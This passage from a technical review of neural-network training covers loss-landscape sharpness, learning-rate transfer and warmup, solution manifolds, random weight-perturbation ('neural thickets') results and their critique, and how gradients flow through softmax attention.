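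*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) measured the sharpness throughout training to see why this works. The paper multiplied the Hessian by the same factor as the learning rate, so that the measured sharpness shows directly which $\eta_0$ is stable. For a two-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, the curves for different widths nearly coincided under µP and levelled off close to $2/\eta_0$. With constant-kernel scaling, the sharpness fell as the network became wider, and the best learning rate changed with width. The paper attributes this to the lack of feature learning, because the sharpness cannot increase if the kernel cannot change. The curves also separated with conventional scaling, and the learning rate did not transfer. Some of the experiments were repeated with image models on ImageNet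 and with GPT-2 on text.

Under µP, wider networks trained faster, and the gap in loss from a very wide reference network grew over time. Sharpness was the same at all widths, so the wider networks' advantage in loss did not come from lower sharpness.

Noci and colleagues suggest that the sharpness may match so closely because it tends to move toward the limit during training. Networks that all train at the edge of stability with the same $\eta_0$ must end up with about the same sharpness, so their agreement late in training is weak evidence about the underlying landscape. The depth experiments by Noci and colleagues are more informative, because the sharpness stayed below the limit by a growing margin and still followed nearly the same course at every depth.

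Sharpness can also grow with depth unless the layers are rescaled. In a chain of $L$ single-weight layers, $f = w_1w_2\cdots w_L$, trained to output 1, the flattest solution has sharpness $L$. With skip connections, each layer multiplies its input by $1 + v_i$, and the sharpness at the solution where every $v_i$ is zero is still $L$. Multiplying each $v_i$ by $1/\sqrt{L}$ reduces the sharpness to 1 at every depth. Noci and colleagues used this factor, and the learning rate then transferred across depth as well as width. The learning rate did not transfer when each skip connection spanned several layers, as it does in transformers.

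### Measuring sharpness in language models

Computing the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian takes up to hundreds of passes through the model, and the fast attention code in common use often does not support the second derivatives this requires. Most studies have therefore stopped at about 10 million weights. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, measure something cheaper. They take the direction in which the optimiser is about to move and find the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which that move would raise the loss:

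1. Starting from a guess, double or halve the learning rate until the loss after the step crosses its current value.
2. Halve the resulting interval repeatedly until its ends agree to within one part in 16.

Finding $\eta_c$ takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The quantity $2/\eta_c$ is called the critical sharpness. For plain gradient descent, if the loss surface is close to a parabola, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by how much of the gradient lies along its eigenvector. It therefore cannot exceed the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue.

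For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the surface after Adam has rescaled each weight, and momentum also raises the limit. Without weight decay, Kalra and colleagues give it as

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

which is $38/\eta$ for the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. They trained a GPT-style transformer with about 100 million weights, raising the learning rate at first, then holding it constant and finally lowering it. The rescaled sharpness fell while the learning rate rose, stayed at the limit while it was constant, and rose when it fell. The critical sharpness followed a similar course slightly below the limit.

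Kalra and colleagues then measured the critical sharpness of saved copies of OLMo 2 7B. It dropped rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter stage that followed. The edge of stability would predict this, because the learning rate declined after a warmup of 2,000 steps, so the limit kept rising. The measurement is approximate because they used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and had to rebuild Adam's running averages without access to the originals. Their results track single models over time and do not compare the sharpness of large and small ones.

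### Why training starts with small steps

Language-model training almost always begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut the warmup to 16 steps to see what it prevents, using transformers with 93 million and 170 million weights. In every run the loss stopped falling near the end of the shortened warmup, and it spiked higher when the peak learning rate was larger. The same happened with Muon, a more stable optimiser than AdamW, and in runs with small batches and no warmup.

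One explanation is that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were extremely low before training, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply over the early steps. The same early fall occurred in models with up to 530 million weights. A learning rate that is safe later in training is therefore too large at the beginning. Zhou and colleagues recommend a longer warmup for a higher peak learning rate. In their tests, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak between about 0.0005 and 0.004, but did not grow further at 0.008.

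The two-weight network shows why raising the learning rate gradually is gentler. Starting from (5, 0.1), a learning rate of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.125 to 8.7, while a rate of 0.081, barely above the limit, raises it only to 0.17, and the sharpness settles at about 24. A slow warmup can bring the sharpness down through many small disturbances instead of one large one.

The early fall in sharpness can be read in two ways. Zhou and colleagues describe a landscape that flattens as training proceeds and then tolerates larger steps, while Kalra and colleagues describe a rising learning rate that pushes the sharpness down. Both may be at work, and a run with a permanently tiny learning rate would help to separate them. Attention scores that grow too large can also destabilise training, so sharpness is not the only possible cause of early spikes in transformers.

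### Comparing small and large language models

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared models with 14 million to 472 million weights. At saved points during training, they moved the weights forwards and backwards along the next update and recorded the loss. Early in training, the loss curves were much sharper for the larger models. In all the models, the sharpness along the update peaked and then fell before the loss began to improve more slowly, usually after 5,000 to 6,000 steps.

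The larger models nevertheless did better. Progress slowed at a loss of 4.05 in the smallest model and 3.16 in the largest, which also improved faster afterwards. Mircea and colleagues trace much of the early advantage to larger gradients in the first few dozen steps. In a conventionally scaled network, steepness and sharpness can grow together because the tangent kernel determines both, so a sharper surface need not mean slower training if the learning rate is small enough. Mircea and colleagues found that the later slowdown came mainly from conflict between tokens, where a change that improves some predictions makes others worse, rather than from steps that overshoot.

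The three studies of language models seem to disagree about what happens after the early phase, but they did not measure the same thing.

| Study | Weights | Measure | Course during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | about 100 million, and 7 billion | how far one can go along the update before the loss rises | falls early, then rises as the learning rate declines |
| Zhou and colleagues | 93 to 530 million | largest eigenvalues of the Hessian | jump after the first step, then fall steeply |
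| Mircea and colleagues | 14 to 472 million | curvature along the update, per unit of distance | rises to a peak, then falls |

Adam's rescaling probably accounts for part of the difference. If all the gradients shrink tenfold while the Hessian stays the same, the rescaled curvature grows tenfold. The plain curvature that Zhou, Mircea and their colleagues measured can therefore fall while the curvature that limits Adam's learning rate rises. Mircea and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so the limit on stable curvature did not rise as it did for OLMo 2 7B.

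### How much of "bigger is smoother" holds

The best direct evidence that width lowers curvature comes from the small networks of Sareen and colleagues, but scaling may account for some of the drop. Under µP, the unscaled Hessian can shrink as a network becomes wider, while the learning rate grows to match. In that case, a lower top eigenvalue would not allow a larger $\eta_0$. Noci and colleagues corrected for this and found the same sharpness at every width. The falling condition number and the smaller number of training steps are stronger evidence. Multiplying the whole Hessian by a constant doesn't change its condition number.

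Correct scaling keeps the largest stable learning rate, in suitably scaled units, roughly constant as the network grows, rather than making the loss surface smoother. Without it, greater width can make the surface sharper, as in the conventional row of the table above, and greater depth makes it sharper in the chain of single-weight layers.

No measurement described here shows that larger language models have smoother landscapes than smaller ones. The only direct comparison, by Mircea and colleagues, used models without µP and found that the larger ones had less smooth landscapes early in training. They also lowered the peak learning rate as the models grew, from 0.0013 for 14 million weights to 0.00049 for 472 million. OLMo 7B, the predecessor of OLMo 2, had a peak learning rate of 0.0003.

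## How much of weight space holds good solutions

Another proposed reason why size helps is that larger networks have more good weight settings, so a search finds one sooner. This is hard to measure because a set of solutions can have a very high dimension and still have zero volume in weight space.

### Solutions form surfaces, not points

*The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers a network with $n$ weights, one output and smooth activations, trained with a squared-error loss on $d$ examples, where $n > d$. It proves that if any weight setting fits every example, the settings that do so typically form a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$, as expected from $d$ equations in $n$ unknowns.

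The proof collects the errors on all the examples into one function of the weights,

$$H(w) = (f_1(w) - y_1,\; \dots,\; f_d(w) - y_d),$$

and the solutions are the points where $H(w) = 0$. If the gradients of the $d$ errors are linearly independent there, each example removes exactly one dimension. They can fail to be independent, but a classical result, Sard's theorem, implies that an arbitrarily small change to the labels avoids this. For example, if the target of the two-weight network were 0 instead of 1, its solutions would be the two lines $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$, which cross at the origin. Changing the target to 0.001 separates them into two smooth curves.

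At such a solution the Hessian has $d$ positive eigenvalues and $n - d$ zeros. With a million weights, 10,000 examples and one output, 990,000 directions are flat. Each extra output adds one equation per example, so a network with ten outputs would have 900,000 flat directions.

Cooper proved that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least $d$ units of a suitable type. The proof projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then sets the first unit to switch on just before the first point, the second just before the second, and so on. The output at the first point then depends on only the first unit, the output at the second on only the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one at a time to fit each point in turn.

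Solutions can still be rare. A line drawn on a wall has a dimension of 1, but a dart thrown at the wall will almost surely miss it. The success of a random search depends on how thick the region of low loss around the surface is. Near a minimum, adding independent noise of size $\sigma$ to every weight raises the loss on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a few steep directions can make a random step raise the loss sharply even if nearly all the others are flat. The theorem also doesn't cover language-model pretraining, where tokens outnumber weights.

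### Paths between separately trained networks

A surface can also be in several pieces. The two-weight network's branches are separate, because any path between them must cross $w_1 = 0$, where the loss is ½. A second unit joins them. The network $f = a_1w_1 + a_2w_2$ has a loss of zero everywhere on the path

$$(a_1, w_1, a_2, w_2) = (\cos t,\; \cos t,\; \sin t,\; \sin t),$$

because $\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t = 1$. As $t$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, the first unit goes from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and the second does all the work while the first changes sign.

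In 2018 two groups found such paths between real image classifiers. Timur Garipov and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts. The loss was high on the straight line between them, so they joined the networks by a bent path and trained the position of the bend to lower the average loss along the path. The loss stayed nearly constant along the resulting path. Felix Draxler and colleagues found similar paths with a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. These results show that separately trained networks need not sit in isolated valleys. However, both groups had to search for the paths, and a thin path in a million dimensions can exist even if good solutions are rare.

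Some of the separation between good solutions comes only from the order of the hidden units. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ equivalent copies. In the two-unit example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are copies of each other, yet their midpoint has a loss of 1/8. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that matching the units of one network to those of another can remove almost all of the barrier between them, even along a straight line. This worked for very wide image networks, but barriers remained in narrower ones.

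There is less evidence for transformers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, point out that attention has a further symmetry: rotating the queries and keys together leaves every match between them unchanged. Reordering units cannot undo such a rotation. In 2024 Neha Verma and Maha Elbayad matched the units of separately trained language transformers and found that this lowered the barriers compared with plain averaging but did not remove them.

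### The flat region around a trained language model

Chen and colleagues measured thickness directly by adding random noise to every weight of chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then testing them on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed at 0.76 and 0.84 until the noise reached 0.0015 per weight. The refusal score stayed perfect up to 0.001. The programming score was less stable. It fell from 0.88 to 0.74 as the noise grew to 0.004, then to 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006.

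Chen and colleagues call this flat region a basin, and it was wider in larger models. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-weight model had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. These widths apply only to random directions. When they used gradients to search for the most harmful direction, the smallest step they plotted destroyed every ability.

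Much of the basin's shape comes from the scoring method. A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, and the answer changes only when another token overtakes the model's first choice. Suppose a model scores the correct token 3 higher than its only rival. Noise that reduces this lead to 1 raises the loss on that token from 0.05 to 0.31, but the model still answers correctly. When Chen and colleagues used a measure based on likelihood, they found a smooth surface with no flat floor. In a 127-million-weight model that they trained themselves, noise of 0.005 raised the loss by 0.02. Doubling the noise to 0.01 raised the loss by 0.08, four times as much, as on a parabola. At higher noise levels, the loss rose even faster.

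Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a rounding effect. Noise often changed the wording of a refusal even though the model always picked its top-scoring token, so some of the top-scoring tokens must have changed while the meaning survived. That is a fair point, but a refusal can be worded in many ways and still pass. The basin's flat floor and sharp edge come from how the benchmark scores answers, while the likelihood worsens gradually as noise is added.

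Basin width also depends on how a model was trained. Chen and colleagues trained the same small model with noise added to its weights at every step. After training, its loss was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, 3.11 compared with 3.05, but adding noise of 0.02 to the weights raised it only to 3.19, while the ordinary model's rose to 3.68.

### Improving a model by random guessing

In a flat basin, random changes to the weights do no harm. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further, claiming that many random changes around large pretrained models help. They added noise of 0.001 per weight to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted how often the changed model did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle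 that asks for a calculation reaching a target number, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. They described small models as haystacks with a few needles and large ones as thickets of experts.

Part of this rise can be explained without experts. If noise merely reshuffled which questions a model got right, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original. The share that gained at least 5 per cent is better evidence of experts, and it grew with size too. Gan and Isola also found that changes that helped on one task often hurt on others, and more so in larger models. They interpret this as specialisation, but rankings would also differ from task to task if they were mostly due to luck.

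To use the thicket, they designed a procedure called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise of 0.001 to 0.003 per weight.
2. Test every copy on the same 200 training questions and keep the best 50.
3. Let these 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a vote over repeated answers from the unaltered model and that of GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for training a finished model further.

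| Model | Task | Original | Vote without noise | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Countdown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| | GSM8K | 39.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| | GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| | GSM8K | 82.9 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 |

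RandOpt matched or beat the standard methods in most of Gan and Isola's tests, without computing any gradients. The comparison favours RandOpt, because it takes a vote over 50 answers while the GRPO model answers once. When Gan and Isola also used voting with the conventionally trained models, those models reached about 79 per cent on Countdown with OLMo 3.

For the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with a strict answer checker, 19.0 points of the improvement came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

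### The same gain with the weights left alone

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced large gains with the released code and then examined which parts of RandOpt produced them. They kept the selection and the vote and changed only where they added the noise.

On Countdown, OLMo 3 scored 66.6 per cent unaltered and 90.8 per cent with noise added to all its weights. Adding noise to just one component of its first layer block produced at least 85 per cent of that gain, for each component tested.

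Dufour and colleagues then kept the model's weights fixed and added noise to its outputs. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. They gave each copy of the model its own list of random numbers, one per token, and added it to the logits at every step and for every question. Each copy therefore consistently favoured some tokens over others. With 1,000 copies, this raised OLMo 3's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. Adding noise to the weights gave 74.7 per cent with 1,000 copies and 80.7 per cent with 5,000.

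They also repeated the comparison with Gan and Isola's own prompts and scoring, using 5,000 copies and 50 voters. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Task | Original | Noise in all weights | Noise in logits only | Vote without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Countdown | 0.3 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
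| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, the two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 cases. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three.

The two papers disagree most in the last column. Gan and Isola reported that voting without noise barely helped OLMo 3 on Countdown, at 66.8 per cent, whereas Dufour and colleagues measured 92.0. Voting helps only if the answers differ, so a setting that made the model's repeated answers nearly identical would explain the lower figure, though neither paper establishes this as the cause. If the higher figure is right, sampling and voting account for the whole gain on that task. Selection still matters for weaker models, which produce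 too many bad answers for an unfiltered vote to work.

Some of the gains have even simpler explanations. On MATH-500, allowing answers of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024 raised the unaltered OLMo 3's score from 51.0 to 63.3 per cent. On a chemistry task with ten classes, all three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9 per cent with either kind of noise, the score a model would get by always naming the most common class.

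Dufour and colleagues explain the match between the two methods with a first-order approximation. A small change $\sigma\epsilon$ in the weights shifts the logits by about $\sigma J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. On Countdown, this approximation reproduced 90 per cent of the changes in the model's top token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 76 per cent at 0.002 and 47 per cent at 0.004. It is therefore more accurate at the lower end of the noise range that RandOpt uses.

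### How good the single guesses are

Whether good solutions are dense depends on how accurate single models are, and a vote among models can be much more accurate than any one of them. If each model is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer usually wins. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, ran RandOpt on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. The best of 1,000 copies changed test accuracy by between −1.2 and +6.5 points, while a vote among the best 20 added 3.3 to 34.6 points. On Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model, the best copy scored 18.9 per cent and the vote scored 50.1 per cent.

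Luck also affects which copy scores best. At an accuracy of two-thirds, a score on 200 questions has a sampling error of about 3.3 points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models could appear up to 11 points better than the rest. Real copies give many of the same answers, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Dufour and colleagues found that the best copy of OLMo 3 gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used to select it, but 2.4 on new ones. On new questions, the selected copies averaged 69.7 per cent, random copies 69.4 and the original 67.7.

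A higher proportion of good copies does not fully explain better votes either. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) adapts the noise to the model's architecture, which makes high-scoring copies more common on GSM8K. Based on that increase alone, it should need 1.2 to 1.8 times fewer copies than RandOpt, but 25 of its copies did better than 300 of RandOpt's, which is at least 12 times fewer.

A much better single model can exist close to the original, but finding it took gradient-based training. Gan and Isola fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers of its own RandOpt voters, which raised its GSM8K accuracy from 58.8 to 74.9 per cent. The vote scored 76.4 per cent, and the best single random copy scored 67.9 per cent.

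### What is left of the density claim

The finding that larger models tolerate random noise better is well supported, at least within the Qwen2.5 family, where both Chen and colleagues and Gan and Isola measured it up to 32 billion weights. The finding is also stronger than it looks, because noise of the same size per weight moves a model a total distance proportional to the square root of its number of weights. The 32-billion-weight model was therefore moved eight times as far as the 0.5-billion-weight one, yet its performance fell less.

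The claim that this neighbourhood is full of experts has much weaker support. Most of RandOpt's gains come from varied answers, filtering and voting, and the individual copies are only slightly better than the original. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights, so nobody has yet tested whether logit noise still matches weight noise at the sizes where Gan and Isola found experts to be densest. In a vision model with 6.7 billion weights, weight noise added at most one point on images unlike the training data, while logit noise added 5 to 6.

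A dense thicket of good solutions around trained weights would not explain why large networks train well from scratch. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. They also saw this difference between untrained and trained weights in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. With random starting weights, none of 1,000 noisy copies continued a test line well. After training on many kinds of curve, some copies did. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already so accurate that adding noise did not improve it. Good solutions became common near the weights only after gradient descent had trained the network on varied data.

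## What attention computes and how the error signal reaches it

Most of the theory so far concerns layers that apply the same weights to every input. An attention layer also computes multipliers from the input, and gradient descent has to train the weights that compute them. Whether this works depends on how much of the error at the layer's output gets back to those weights.

### The formula

The form of attention in today's language models goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. The layer first multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three weight matrices:

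$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what token $i$ looks for, the key $k_i$ what it offers for matching, and the value $v_i$ what it passes on. The output for token $i$ then takes three steps:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ measures how well query $i$ matches key $j$. The softmax turns each query's scores into positive attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. For all tokens at once, the output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key.

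The original transformer ran eight such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, with 64 entries per key. In a language model, a token must not use information from later tokens, so the layer sets the later tokens' scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Suppose one query attends to three tokens with scalar values 3, 0 and 0. If the scores are equal, each weight is 1/3 and the output $o$ is 1. If the correct output is 3, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(o-3)^2$ is 2. The layer could reach zero loss by putting all its weight on the first token.

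Attention weights depend on what the tokens contain, so attention resembles a computer program that reads from an address it has just calculated. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what it reads and writes. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is linear in the token vectors. The query and key matrices affect only the attention weights, so any error signal that trains them must pass through the softmax.

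### Averaging instead of choosing

Gradient descent could not train the scores if the layer used the more direct design of picking one token and ignoring the rest. In the three-token example, suppose the layer reads only the highest-scoring token. A tiny increase in the first token's score almost never changes which token scores highest, so the output stays the same and the slope is zero. When the first token overtakes the others, the output jumps from 0 to 3.

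The first neural networks with learned addressing avoided the problem by averaging. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a recurrent translation network that takes a weighted average over the source words for each word it produces, so the gradient can pass through the alignment. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a network that compressed the whole sentence into one vector scored 17.82. Averaging also suits translation. For example, the network needs to see "man" to translate "the" in "the man" as *l'*.

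In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached a memory to a neural network and made every read and write "blurry", so that each operation acted on all memory locations to some degree. The network could find a location by its content, using a softmax over the similarities between a key and each stored vector.

Hard selection can be trained by sampling. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built both kinds of attention into a network that captions images, with 196 locations to choose from in each image. The hard version treats the attention weights as probabilities and draws one location at random. It is trained with a method called REINFORCE, which raises the probability of draws that led to a good caption.

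The gradient estimates from this method are right on average but very noisy. In the three-token example, drawing the first token gives a loss of 0 and drawing either of the others gives 4.5. The estimated gradient for the second token's score is 0, 3 or −1.5 when the draw picks the first, second or third token. The average is 0.5, which correctly lowers the score of a worthless token, but the standard deviation is about 1.9 and one draw in three raises the score. Xu and colleagues reduced the noise in several ways, including subtracting a running average of recent results and replacing the sample with the soft average half of the time.

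With these remedies, hard attention did slightly better on most of the reported measures. On the largest dataset it scored 25.0 against 24.3 on one version of BLEU, though soft attention led by 23.9 to 23.0 on METEOR. So soft attention prevailed in later models for reasons other than caption quality. It trains with ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients layer by layer, but, as *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) notes, the network has to process every location each time.

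### The gradient of a score

Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $o$ of one query. In the three-token example, $u = 1 - 3 = -2$. The signal that reaches score $s_j$ follows in three steps:

1. Raising $s_j$ slightly raises its own weight at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_j a_k$.
2. The output therefore changes at the rate $a_j v_j - a_j \sum_k a_k v_k$, which is $a_j(v_j - o)$.
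3. The loss changes by the dot product of that change with $u$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)\cdot u.$$

To get the error signal for a token's score, subtract the current weighted average from the token's value, take the dot product with the output error, and multiply by the token's attention weight. For the three tokens this gives −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so gradient descent raises the first token's score and lowers the other two. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the first token's weight is 0.79, the output is 2.36, and the loss has dropped from 2 to 0.20.

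If only one of 1,000 tokens is useful, all have equal weights, and the values and target are the same, the gradient for the useful token's score is about −0.009, roughly 150 times weaker. The same step would raise that token's weight from 0.1 per cent to only about 0.1009 per cent.

Unequal weights can weaken the signal as well. With two tokens, the error signal reaching the scores is multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 for equal weights and almost zero when one token has nearly all the weight. This is why Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product of 64 entries has a standard deviation of 8. A gap of 8 between two scores makes $a(1-a)$ about 0.0003. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and raises the factor to about 0.2.

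Small attention weights, which shrink the gradient, are common in practice. In a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, *LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2024) found about 80 per cent of attention weights below 0.001 and about 20 per cent below one ten-millionth. It proposed replacing the average $\sum_j a_j v_j$ with $\log \sum_j a_j e^{v_j}$, which passes back a larger gradient. Average accuracy on later tests rose by up to 1.44 per cent.

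The gain is modest given that the original formula is supposed to leave most scores with little gradient, but there are reasons to expect this. The training sequences had 1,024 tokens, so the average attention weight is about 0.002 whatever the model has learned. Most tokens are also irrelevant to any given query, so a weak signal is appropriate for them. The AdamW optimizer used in training compensates for gradients that are uniformly small. And since the new formula behaves somewhat like a maximum, part of the improvement may come from its different output rather than a better gradient.

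### Two ways to lose the signal

The score gradients can be zero even if the error is large and the attention weights are equal.

This happens first when all the values are the same, because each $v_j$ then equals the average $o$. Suppose all three tokens have the value 1 and the target is still 3. Raising any one attention weight on its own would lower the loss, but the softmax can raise one weight only by lowering others, so the output stays at 1 and the loss does not change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that something similar occurs in trained models. If several tokens carry nearly the same useful content, the gradient for an attention score is close to zero even when the gradient for the attention weight is large. Researchers who use gradients to find the important parts of a model can therefore overlook a token that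 matters.

The query also gets no signal when all the keys are the same. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\, k_j,$$

and the score gradients always add up to zero, as −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3 do. With a single shared key $k$, the sum is $k$ times zero. In that case any change to the query moves all the scores by the same amount, and the softmax ignores a shift common to all of them.

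Identical keys move apart during training if the query is not zero and the values differ, because each key then receives a different gradient. But keys and values both come from the token vectors, so similar vectors give similar keys and values. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) gives the gradients for two tokens $x$ and $y$. The difference $x - y$ appears twice in the gradients for the query and key matrices, once through the values and once through the keys. If the two vectors become ten times closer and the output error stays the same, these gradients shrink about a hundredfold.

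### Why queries and keys need each other

A score is a product of a query and a key, so the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. Suppose a single number $w_Q$ sets the query, and the first token's key is another number $w_K$ while the other two keys are zero. The first score is then $w_Q w_K$. While the attention weights are nearly equal, the gradient is about $-\tfrac{4}{3}w_K$ for $w_Q$ and $-\tfrac{4}{3}w_Q$ for $w_K$. If both numbers start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither number changes. This is the same kind of saddle as in the two-weight network, with curvatures of ±4/3 instead of ±1.

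The curvature that lets training escape this saddle equals the score gradient, so training escapes slowly when that gradient is small. With a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement from the saddle takes about 92 steps to grow from one millionth to 0.1 with three tokens, and nearly 13,000 steps with 1,000 tokens.

Attention can still learn if only one factor in the score starts at zero. Bahdanau and colleagues computed each score as a weight vector times the output of a small hidden layer, and started the weight vector at zero. Every score was zero at first, so the network began by averaging all the source words equally. Of the two, only the weight vector got a gradient on the first step, and after that the hidden layer could learn too. Transformers usually start the query and key matrices at random non-zero values, which also avoids the saddle point.

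A conservation law limits how the query and key matrices can change relative to each other. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ in a single attention layer, along with a matching quantity for the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it. Near any point where the matrices meet a rank condition, every conserved quantity is a function of these two.

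In the example with single numbers, $w_Q^2 - w_K^2$ stays constant, so if training starts at (0, 0.5), the two weights can never both become zero, just as an uneven start kept the two-weight network away from its saddle. The difference is exactly constant only for infinitely small steps, and Adam's rescaled updates need not preserve it.

### How attention and values reinforce each other

The values receive their own signal. Token $j$'s value contributes to the output of every query $i$ that attends to it, so its gradient is

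$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\, u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the error gradient at query $i$. The weights that carry values forward also carry errors back, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) calls them "two-way routers". A token that many later tokens attend to collects error signals from all of them.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, combine this formula with the score gradient and describe a positive feedback loop:

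1. If a value helps a query more than the average does, that token's score rises, and so does its attention weight.
2. With a larger weight, the query's error counts for more in the value's gradient, and the value moves further in the direction that reduces that error.
3. The value now helps the query even more, which raises the score again.

The three-token example shows the loop starting. At equal weights, all three values receive the same gradient, −2/3. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1 on both scores and values, the first token's weight is 0.38 and the others' are 0.31. Because its weight is larger, the first value now receives a gradient of −0.68, compared with −0.56 for the other two.

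The loop weakens as the output approaches the target, because $u$ shrinks and both signals fade. It is also limited when several queries attend to the same token. The token's value follows the weighted sum of their errors, so it ends up as a compromise if those errors point in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that multiple heads ease this competition.

They compare the process to expectation-maximisation, a classical clustering method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving each cluster's centre towards its points. The attention weights resemble the assignments, and the values resemble the centres. They present this as an analogy and do not prove that each round improves the fit.

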